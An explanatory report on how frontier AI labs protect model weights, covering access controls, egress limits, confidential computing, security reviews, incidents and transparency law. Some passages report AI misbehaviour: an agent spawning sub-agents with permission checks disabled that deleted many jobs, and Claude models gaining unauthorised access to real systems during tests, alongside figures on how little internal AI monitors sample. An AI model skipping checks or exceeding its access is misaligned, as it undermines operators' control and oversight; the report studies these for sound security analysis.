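At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access then expires automatically. OpenAI described a similar system in 2024, called AccessManager, which also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions than people tended to request. Under either system, stealing one employee's account is no longer enough to reach the weights.

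Similar rules apply to code. OpenAI required several approvals for changes to the code that runs its research systems. RAND's fourth level adds a wait of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that an attacker who had hacked several employees' devices couldn't propose and approve a change overnight. The wait also delays urgent fixes.

Two people can still collude, and an approver who sees hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. Anthropic found evidence of similar fatigue among employees who approved commands for its coding agent. Their review appeared weak against even simple attempts to disguise what a command did. Anthropic's explanation was that people had stopped being careful because almost all of the commands were harmless. Requests for access to weights are rarer and more serious, which should help, but neither company has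 published how often its approvers refuse them.

#### Control of staff devices

Most attackers start without access to the weights, and an employee's computer is an obvious way to get it. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began when attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its employees' devices, and only devices it manages can log in to systems that contain weights. Staff log in with hardware keys that work only on the real website, which protects them from fake login pages. RAND found that for $400 a month, criminals could rent a service that defeated weaker forms of two-step login. Logins to Anthropic's powerful cloud accounts expire after an hour, so a stolen login doesn't work for long. Its most sensitive systems reject requests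 from outside approved networks, so a thief can't use stolen credentials from their own computer.

These rules are a nuisance for engineers, who constantly install new tools and write programs that nobody has approved yet. Anthropic claimed only that its software controls block "less sophisticated malware", and an attacker who takes over an approved program on an approved device may look just like the employee who uses it.

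#### Vetting and monitoring insiders

Some insiders already have the access that an outside attacker would have to steal. RAND recommends background checks for all staff, and extensive screening every six months for those who can reach weights or other sensitive systems. It also recommends giving employees an easy way to report suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where courts convicted an employee of taking data, others had noticed warning signs before the arrest.

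Labs also monitor their systems. Anthropic collects security logs centrally and uses software to search them for unusual activity. It also sets decoys. A typical decoy is a fake weight file that no employee has reason to open, so any access sets off an alarm. Many of the experts RAND consulted considered decoys ineffective. At RAND's fourth level, logs pass through one-way hardware to a separate network, where an insider cannot edit them.

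Strict vetting is difficult in a small, international labour market. Thiergart argued that US security clearances take too long for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens. Thiergart also argued that the extreme separation of projects usual in secret government work would slow research too much. OpenAI has adopted a milder form of separation in which, according to The Decoder, employees can now see only the projects for which they have specific clearance.

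The most trusted employees remain the hardest to guard against. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's current safeguards are not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Controls such as two-person approval make theft harder for these insiders, but Anthropic doesn't claim they would prevent it.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

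If an attacker gets past all these controls and can read the weights, the size of the file still helps the lab. Take a file of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 10 gigabits a second, 16 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.
- At 10 megabits a second, 16 trillion ÷ 10 million = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

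The slower limit gives a lab more time to detect the theft and cut the connection. Even a well-staffed security team could easily miss a theft that takes 27 minutes. When OpenAI monitors its own models for dangerous behaviour, for example, it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem and gives staff another 30 to rule out a false alarm. A theft that takes 18 days gives a lab many more chances to catch it. But the extra time helps only if someone is watching, because a slow, steady transfer can be less conspicuous than a sudden one.

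The real margin is also smaller than calculated. RAND warned that a copy with only 4 bits per weight can still perform well. If the original uses 16 bits, that copy is a quarter of the size and would take 4.6 days to transfer out. Many models also consist partly of separate "experts", so a fraction of the file might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. A quarter of the smaller copy would take about 28 hours. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful part of a file is at most a tenth of its full size.

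A speed limit alone also doesn't cap the total amount of data sent. Over a year, a 10-megabit connection could carry almost 20 full copies of the file. RAND's fourth level therefore limits the total output of all connections to a share of the file's size, such as 5 percent a year. For a 2-terabyte file, that is 100 gigabytes, or about 25 kilobits a second on average. RAND wants hardware to enforce this limit, for instance cables that cannot carry more, because an attacker who controls a computer could switch off a limit set in software.

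Anthropic called its own limits on outbound data "preliminary" in 2025 and didn't give the rate. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker would struggle to steal a model undetected, even after compromising much of the company's systems. Setting them had already made unusual transfers easier to notice, because Anthropic first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. The company also saw the limits as preparation for cutting some systems off from outside networks completely, if that became necessary.

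Limits on transfer speed also slow people who have good reasons to move large files. A lab that trains a model in one data centre and serves customers from another has to send the whole weight file between them, which would take 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second. The lab needs a faster route for approved transfers, and an attacker will look for that route too. The first item on Anthropic's 2025 list of remaining work was reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

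Egress limits work only against the theft of large files over a network. They don't stop someone from walking out with a disk, and they don't protect research ideas. As RAND acknowledged, they would also protect less if small models became dangerous.

### Protecting the servers that answer customers

Servers that answer customers have to send out data all day, which makes a tight limit harder to set. A data centre producing a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, would need 32 megabits a second for the answers alone. The lab could not set the limit below that without cutting off customers, yet an attacker who could use all 32 megabits a second would have the 2-terabyte file in less than six days. Images and video need far more capacity. Demand also varies, so a limit high enough for the busiest hour leaves a lot of unused capacity at night.

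Under RAND's figure of 5 percent a year, such a data centre could send out only about 800 tokens a second, enough for perhaps a dozen customers at once. A lab can do better by setting a separate limit for each group of servers. A group that produces 10,000 tokens a second needs only 320 kilobits a second, and at that rate stealing the file would take more than a year and a half. This protection weakens if an attacker controls many groups at once, so the lab also has to keep the groups well separated and monitor their combined output.

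The other approach is to restrict what kind of data can leave. RAND proposes connecting the protected servers to the outside world through simple, specialised hardware that can pass on requests and answers but cannot run other programs. Monitoring software would raise an alarm if the output didn't look like text or if traffic rose sharply. Thiergart wrote in 2025 that it was an open question whether a lab could serve customers at all at RAND's highest security level.

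#### Confidential computing

A server has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Methods for computing with encrypted numbers exist but are still far too slow for large models. In an ordinary data centre, whoever controls the machine can therefore access the decrypted weights. *Security Model*, a technical guide from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, says that the company supplying the computers "can read anything in host memory" unless confidential computing prevents it.

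Confidential computing uses a sealed area of the hardware, called an enclave, that even the machine's own operating system cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a lab could use one to serve a model:

1. The cloud provider's server starts a small program inside the enclave and copies in the encrypted weights.
2. The hardware measures the program and signs a statement of exactly which code is running.
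3. The key service checks the signature and the code. If both are right, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can read.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave, runs the model, and sends out only the answers.

An attacker who takes over the rest of the server finds only encrypted data, and altered software cannot get the key because its measurement would no longer match.

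AI models run mainly on GPUs, which are separate chips, so the protection has to cover those as well. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from the Stanford research group Hazy Research, describes NVIDIA's H100 as the first GPU to support confidential computing. The server's main processor still handles the weights and the customers' text, so it needs its own enclave, and the data has to stay encrypted as it moves between the processor and the GPU. Large models also run on many GPUs at once, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic excluded the security of the links between GPUs from their study.

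The enclave protects the weights only if the program inside it can be trusted. Someone who tampers with the tools that build the program could make it leak the weights and still pass the hardware's checks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore suggest that the lab and the cloud provider each build the program from the same source code and check that the results are identical. They also advise keeping the program small, with as little outside code as possible.

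Enclaves take a lot of engineering, and they switch off the usual debugging tools, so faults are harder to find. OpenAI warned in 2024 that enclaves on ordinary processors had had security flaws. GPU enclaves have since reached commercial products, and Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service that runs models in them. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), Anthropic said it was still "researching and building" its system. The published design covers only the servers that run finished models, so an unencrypted backup of the weights elsewhere would defeat it. Training inside enclaves is a separate and harder problem.

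### Data centres and cloud providers

Software cannot fully protect a machine from someone who can touch it, so labs also need guards, locks and rules about devices. RAND's third level requires at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route from a public space to the servers, frequent searches for intruders and regular searches for hidden devices. At the fourth level, nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the machines, and technicians remove or disable parts that could transmit data, such as wireless cards and unused ports. Even two people together cannot get in without further approval. OpenAI has proposed research into remote switches that would cut off a data centre or wipe its data after a break-in.

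Such rules slow down repairs and upgrades, which matters when a cluster contains many thousands of chips and some are always failing. They also depend on who runs the building, which often isn't the lab. OpenAI's research systems were on Azure in 2024. According to Anthropic, its main models in early 2026 were available directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could meet its fourth security level, which requires at least a separate room for the lab's machines, but thought a more customised one might.

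A cloud provider controls the building, the machines and the administrative systems that start, copy and reconfigure them. OpenAI argued in 2024 that weights must be protected from unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians, and from anyone who steals their credentials or recruits them. Anthropic requires companies that host its models to have protections equivalent to its own, including two-person code review, access logs, outside security tests and measures against insiders. Critics dispute whether Anthropic's protocol adequately covers the providers' own staff.

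Enclaves reduce this dependence but do not end it. The provider still has to guarantee that nobody has stolen the secret key the hardware uses to sign its statements, because a thief could use it to make a fake enclave look genuine. A provider can also design its systems to keep its own staff out, as Amazon has done with Nitro, but customers find this hard to verify and have to rely on the provider's word or an outside review. In 2024 RAND noted that existing GPU enclaves did not protect against physical attacks, the kind of attack a data-centre technician is best placed to carry out.

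Labs may soon have to trust even more hosts. NVIDIA has published a design that lets companies run a frontier lab's model on their own premises while the lab keeps exclusive control of the weights. Customers would keep their data in-house, but an encrypted copy of the model would sit in a building the lab doesn't guard, on hardware someone else can open.

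## How secure the leading labs are

As of late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic can probably protect their model weights from most criminal hackers, but not from a capable state that makes a serious effort to steal them. Anthropic admits this about its own security, and outside reviewers reached much the same conclusion about both companies. There is less evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and most of it is their own promises.

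### The attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic's current security standard is ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. In August 2026 the company published its second Risk Report, which describes the dangers its models pose and how it manages them. According to a security blog's commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ASL-3 is meant to protect against cybercriminal groups, hacktivists (people who hack for political reasons) and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders, or governments that use new chains of zero-days, which are unknown flaws exploited in sequence to get through successive layers of defence.

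Even if ASL-3 works exactly as intended, it seems to fall short of a full SL3 because it excludes some insiders. RAND's third class of attacker includes an insider who already has access to the lab, so a lab at SL3 should be able to withstand that person as well as a crime syndicate. ASL-3 does not cover insiders who can reach systems that process weights, an exclusion that Anthropic widened in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

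Anthropic wrote in August that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop the attackers it excludes. This is good evidence about Anthropic, because it has little to gain from exaggerating its own weakness. It is weaker evidence about competitors, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems and looks better if they are equally exposed.

The company also expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to attack. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than labs are improving their defences. And as labs make it harder to misuse or copy a model through ordinary customer accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

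The Risk Report lists ten security controls, such as limits on outgoing data. In the public version, Anthropic redacted caveats to six of them and didn't identify which six. Readers therefore can't tell whether a given control has a serious gap, since a caveat might concern a few old machines or an entire cloud provider.

#### Gaps in monitoring

Anthropic was more forthcoming about how it monitors AI agents inside the company. These agents matter for security because they often work with an employee's permissions. One automatic monitor reads all the extended reasoning from the most common agent software. A more thorough monitor, which sees both the instructions and the model's response, covers much less:

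| Internal traffic | Share the thorough monitor checks |
|---|---|
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic in which a model uses tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

At a sampling rate of 0.2 percent, the monitor checks one item in 500. If an agent took 100 harmful actions in that traffic, and the monitor sampled each independently, it would have about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) of checking at least one. It would still have to recognise the action as harmful. After filtering out false alarms, the system passes about 50 cases a week to human researchers.

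Some work was not monitored at all. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an employee whose AI use wasn't being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

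No weights left the company in this incident. But an outside attacker who took over the employee's account could have used the same blind spot, and a careful one wouldn't have deleted anything.

### The gap between Anthropic's plan and its advice

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest at two capability thresholds, where Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, the first level meant to withstand state operations.

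| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use; advice to governments on detecting such threats | Roughly SL4 |
| AI can replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Research into stronger security; records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats | Roughly SL4, and controls that bind every insider, including the chief executive |

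For the second threshold, "dramatically" means that AI doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together have the effect of a ninefold increase in computing power in a normal year. Doubling the pace would make that 81-fold. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes or expects such a doubling and AI's contribution to research is a plausible main cause.

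In November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer in this position should have security close to SL4. But three months before the filing, the company had written that its safeguards were not meant to stop states with new zero-day chains or sophisticated insiders.

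Anthropic hasn't broken a promise, because its policy states that the company cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. The company describes this as a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build better protections while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

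This argument is more convincing for pauses than for security. Better protection makes a lab's own model harder to steal whatever its competitors do. But SL4-scale security would slow the lab's research, and it would help less if a thief could take a similar model from a less secure competitor. The recommended level also depends on other countries and companies. Anthropic would not require developers bound by a credible safety regime to secure their weights against one another.

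Outsiders also can't judge what a lab needs to protect by looking at the models it sells. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes an internal model that Anthropic calls only "Model 2". It is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models at the time. Anthropic doesn't plan to release it, so anyone who stole its weights would have a model that customers can't buy.

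### What the other labs have promised

Other leading labs also publish security commitments, but they don't all measure security the same way. The table compares Anthropic's 2026 policy with the protocols its competitors published in 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that these companies had published fuller protocols by summer 2026, so some details may have changed.

| Lab | Attacker or security level | When it applies |
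|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies | Models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind | RAND levels from SL2 to SL4 | SL2 for serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks; SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research |
| OpenAI | No class of attacker; a list of types of control | Models at its "High" threshold; at "Critical", it halts development until it has specified suitable controls |
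| Meta | No class of attacker; access for a small team and protection against hacking | Models it rates as high-risk; for "critical" ones, it also stops development |
| xAI | Motivated attackers without state backing | Its most important model information |

Google DeepMind's targets are the easiest to compare with outside assessments because they use RAND's scale. But like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presents its highest level as something the whole field needs to adopt. xAI's target is close to SL3, and the company claimed in 2025 to have already met it. OpenAI and Meta describe their security measures but don't say which attackers the measures should stop, so even an inspector with full access would struggle to judge whether they were strong enough.

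### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both labs were at or just below SL3. Reuters summarised the story in *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, published by The Jerusalem Post, but couldn't independently verify it.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has studied how Anthropic and OpenAI protect their systems, told the Financial Times that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said this was well below what a lab needs against a state like China. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, also reports that Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterised and objected that RAND had carried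 them out without access to its internal systems.

The objection has some merit. Outsiders cannot see much of what RAND's benchmarks cover, such as how many people can copy the weights, whether hardware limits outgoing data, and how well the monitoring works. An assessor without access has to rely on public documents, interviews and whatever is visible from the internet, which is a poor basis for distinguishing a lab at SL3 from one just below it. The public accounts also don't make clear whether the rating refers to RAND's list of measures or to the attackers a lab could stop. Nor do they make clear whether it covers training clusters as well as the servers that handle customer requests.

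But the more important finding is that both companies are below SL4. For Anthropic, this doesn't depend on the reviews, because the company's own August report excludes the kinds of attacker that SL4 is meant to stop. OpenAI has made no comparable public admission, so the conclusion about it depends more on Rosen and the unnamed sources.

The same day, Reuters also summarised a New York Times report that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. They had reportedly used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and can move quickly from one target to the next. Reuters couldn't verify that report either. If it is right, agencies with far more experience of foreign spies than any AI company are struggling to keep these hackers out.

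The former officials who spoke to the Financial Times thought the labs could do better. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" and that their spending on security didn't match their warnings about AI. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen wanted labs to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These steps would slow the development of new models, which helps explain why the companies haven't taken all of them.

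### What the known incidents show

Frontier labs have had several publicly known security failures, but there is no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because most well-resourced state attacks stay secret, according to RAND's experts, and a lab with poor monitoring might not notice a theft.

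#### Employees who take research secrets

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The stolen files described the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers, not the weights of a model. According to the original indictment, Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year. Ding copied their contents into a notes program on a company laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped Ding avoid detection. A data-transfer limit designed to stop the theft of terabytes of weights wouldn't have blocked a few hundred documents.

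xAI made a similar accusation in August 2025, when it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer. The company alleged that Li had copied confidential files before leaving to join OpenAI. The lawsuit was about trade secrets, and the accusation alone doesn't establish that Li took anything, let alone weights. Still, both cases fit RAND's concern about people who already have access. An employee who understands the material can also choose the few documents most useful to a competitor.

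#### A small team that broke into OpenAI

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that security researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian company, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude. The break-in is an example of AI making a small team more capable. The three-person team was closer in size to RAND's lone professional than to its ten-person criminal syndicate.

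The Hacktron case is evidence that OpenAI's systems were too easy to get into, but not that anyone stole model weights or that a similar team could. After getting in, a thief would still have had to reach the weights and move them out.

#### Contractors who used a restricted model

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic received an outside tip about the incident with the contractors. A few contractors at companies that label training data had used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. The incident did not involve stolen weights or an attack on Anthropic's main network.

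The route was open for several weeks, and the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the problem only when someone outside the company reported it. It then cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes and fixed the flaw the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data.

The contractors also had access to the model without the filters that normally block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic mistakenly ran all its traffic from human-feedback contractors this way from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody reviewed those requests.

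Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 that weren't part of deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Still, the case suggests that securing a model's weights may not be enough to contain a dangerous capability. For two weeks, the contractors had access to a powerful model without one of its main safeguards, which is much of what someone stealing the weights would want. They had no permanent copy, so Anthropic could revoke their access.

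#### A test environment that wasn't isolated

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had also connected the models to the internet.

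According to thezvi, the models had this unintended access in 141,006 test runs. Anthropic discovered the problem only when it did a large review of old tests after a security incident at OpenAI. The models didn't steal any weights, but labs use the same type of barrier to isolate training clusters. A lab can't rely on that isolation unless it regularly tests whether it works.

### Copying a model through its answers

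A lab could protect its weights perfectly and still lose some of its lead through distillation. In September 2026, the US government issued an advisory on distillation, and Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of trying to extract and replicate Claude's abilities. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes the accusations, and Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) presents cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. Both the accusations and the cases come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors.

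Distillation gets around defences designed for large files. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic assumed that a successful attack would need about 10,000 transcripts or more, and that the copied model would have to improve at coding, hacking or biology tasks. If each transcript has 50,000 tokens and each token takes up four bytes, 10,000 transcripts take up about 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of a 2-terabyte weight file. An attacker could collect them over weeks from many customer accounts, and each request could look like ordinary use. Limits on outgoing data have to let the responses through because the servers must be able to answer customers.

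#### Defences against distillation

Anthropic tries to make its models' answers less useful for training other models. It gives customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Claude Fable 5, it also has a smaller model paraphrase many of the comments Fable writes between actions, since these can reveal how it solves a problem.

The company tested these measures by training other models on the altered transcripts. Those models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. As of July 2026 the combined defence applied only to Fable 5, and a bug had weakened it on one service for a few days after the model's launch. Anthropic described the defence as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around it.

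Labs can also leak their models' reasoning by accident. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security company Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long session so that a model can continue working on it. The flaw let Xint's researchers move reasoning traces, a model's step-by-step working, from one model to another. This could have made distillation cheaper, but Xint's finding doesn't show that a competitor exploited the flaw.

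#### What this means for protecting weights

Protecting weights still matters, because distillation copies only some of a model's abilities, and the copier has to pay for training and start from a reasonably good model. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities without having to train anything. Anthropic has observed that better defences against distillation give a determined competitor more reason to steal the weights instead. A lab that improves only one of these defences may push attackers towards the other route.

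Labs protect weights mainly by restricting their own staff and machines. Preventing distillation affects customers, because labs show them less of the model's reasoning and may ask them to prove who they are. Anthropic is moving towards keeping customer data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because it can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests over time. Customers who chose Anthropic because it would not keep their data may object.

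### Steps under way

Anthropic's longer-term plans include what it calls "moonshot" research into unusual ways of protecting its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company had chosen two such projects and started work on them by April 2026. Anthropic redacted parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid revealing too much to attackers about its current protections, but all full-time employees can read the full version. Starting research is a modest milestone, and Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than firm commitments.

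The company also wants to keep complete records of its critical AI development and use AI systems to search them for signs of intruders, suspicious insiders and misbehaving models. This would address the gaps its August report described, but it would also create a large store of sensitive information that would need protection.

Companies may not be able to take some measures alone. Rosen argued that the US government should give labs classified assessments of the threats they face and access to specialised expertise. This could help because a private security team may not know which methods foreign intelligence services are using. The arrangement would require more employees with security clearances.

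The most expensive recent step was Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed it by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably models behave as their developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. According to an account of the delay linked from EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research.

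Six weeks is long enough to close some known gaps, such as exceptions to existing controls or clusters without monitoring, but probably too short for the changes to data centres that SL4 may require. The delay does help immediately, because there is no new weight file to steal until the training run begins.

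## The case for requiring labs to publish their protocols

Outsiders know more about Anthropic's security than about OpenAI's, largely because Anthropic chose to publish which attackers its safeguards are not meant to stop. Supporters of mandatory publication want a law that requires every large developer to publish its safety and security protocol and punishes any developer that lies about whether it follows the protocol.

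The idea gained ground after September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI. The policy analyst Dean Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had disagreed about the bill, but they jointly proposed transparency measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wanted labs to announce major new capabilities when they first observe them, and to publish both the goals they train models to pursue and their safety cases, which are arguments for why a particular model won't cause a catastrophe. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers.

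Newsom had meanwhile asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose their practices and independent experts check them. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed legally requiring large developers to publish a protocol, certify that they were following it, and publish a summary of their tests with each new model. Two days after that, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced similar requirements for SB 53, a California bill that the state passed later in 2025.

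Some of these advocates have a stake in the result. Anthropic already had a protocol, so it was mostly proposing that competitors do the same. Ball now works at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California group, works at Anthropic. Their arguments may still be right, but a lab's support for a rule is poor evidence that the rule is strict enough.

### Risks the public can't see

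Testing before sale works well for products that mainly endanger their buyers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that powerful models are different because they can harm people who never use them, even before release. A thief might take the weights, an employee might misuse the model, or the model might act against its developer's wishes. Theft is harder to rule out than the other two, because a lab can prevent employee misuse by switching the model off, but the weights remain worth stealing as long as the lab keeps them. METR concludes that people exposed to these risks deserve to know what the lab is doing about them.

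The harm a theft would do to others is also a reason to expect labs to spend too little on security. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would cost a lab $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. A new control costs $100 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft by two percentage points. The control saves the lab an average of 0.02 × $2 billion = $40 million a year, so a lab that counts only its own losses won't buy it. It saves society as a whole 0.02 × $22 billion = $440 million a year, so the lab would bear the whole cost and get less than a tenth of the benefit. Nobody knows the real figures, and people who run labs may care about more than the company's losses.

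Publication doesn't make the lab pay the other $20 billion, but it lets customers, investors and legislators see weak security and respond to it. It is therefore a weaker remedy for underspending than a law that requires the control. Publication helps other people prepare more directly. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a 2025 article that collects supporters' views, points out that biosecurity experts and officials need to hear quickly if a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

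Ball and Kokotajlo also made a democratic argument. The leading labs all say that society should set AI policy through democratic deliberation, but people can't deliberate about systems they don't know exist. Ball and Kokotajlo warned in TIME that a misinformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to pass necessary ones, so their argument also appeals to people wary of regulation. They thought companies might even build systems that could change the world almost entirely in secret. Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" is a mild example, since the public knows about it only because Anthropic chose to describe it.

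#### The tobacco precedent

Bommasani and colleagues support the argument with history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first American warning label, in 1966, read only that cigarettes "may be hazardous". Lawsuits eventually exposed what the companies knew, and a 1998 settlement committed them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Oil companies behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

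The tobacco companies hid their findings, and a duty to publish their safety procedures might have revealed very little. This history therefore supports publishing test results, and protecting employees who know about them, more than it supports publishing protocols.

AI companies publish safety policies and test results voluntarily, so they can stop. Some commenters on a draft of Bommasani and colleagues' report cited these disclosures when they objected that AI companies behave much better than tobacco companies did. But Transformer reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about the model's safety tests, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety document. Anthropic argued that a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models become more powerful.

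### Labs know more than regulators

Supporters of publication argue that nobody in government knows enough to choose particular safeguards and order labs to adopt them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that managing AI risks takes up-to-date information, much of which the developers hold.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic favoured transparency first. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Amodei thought detailed laws written then would probably impose pointless paperwork and miss the most serious risks. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to control later.

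A duty to publish avoids some of this difficulty. The law requires the lab to have a protocol and tell the truth about it, but the lab decides which tests the protocol contains. If researchers find a better test, the lab can switch to it without waiting for the legislature. Anthropic wrote that evaluation methods go out of date within months. A law that named a particular biology test in 2024 might still require that test long after every new model could pass it.

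The argument is much stronger for tests of dangerous abilities than for security, because measures like two-person approval and physical login keys don't become obsolete in a few months. RAND's experts mostly agreed on the measures for SL1 to SL3, so a legislature could require those without much guesswork. It has a better reason to hold back at SL4 and SL5, where the experts disagreed and some of the hardware is still new. A law requiring publication could also set a minimum standard for the well-understood measures, though Anthropic warned in 2025 against "rigid government-imposed standards".

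### What readers can do with a protocol

People outside a lab can compare its public promises with those of other labs and ask about the differences. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels to describe its security targets, while OpenAI's 2025 protocol doesn't name a class of attacker. A journalist or a large customer can ask OpenAI why without needing access to its systems.

Bommasani and colleagues think such comparisons could create a "race to the top". If companies disclose their practices and independent experts verify them, a company that does less than its competitors will stand out and attract scrutiny. The group called openness about how labs protect their weights "a clear priority". They found it was often unclear whether leading developers used measures such as confidential computing or checks for insider threats. In a 2024 index they cited, 14 developers scored an average of 47 percent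 for transparency about risks but only 31 percent for transparency about what they were doing to reduce them.

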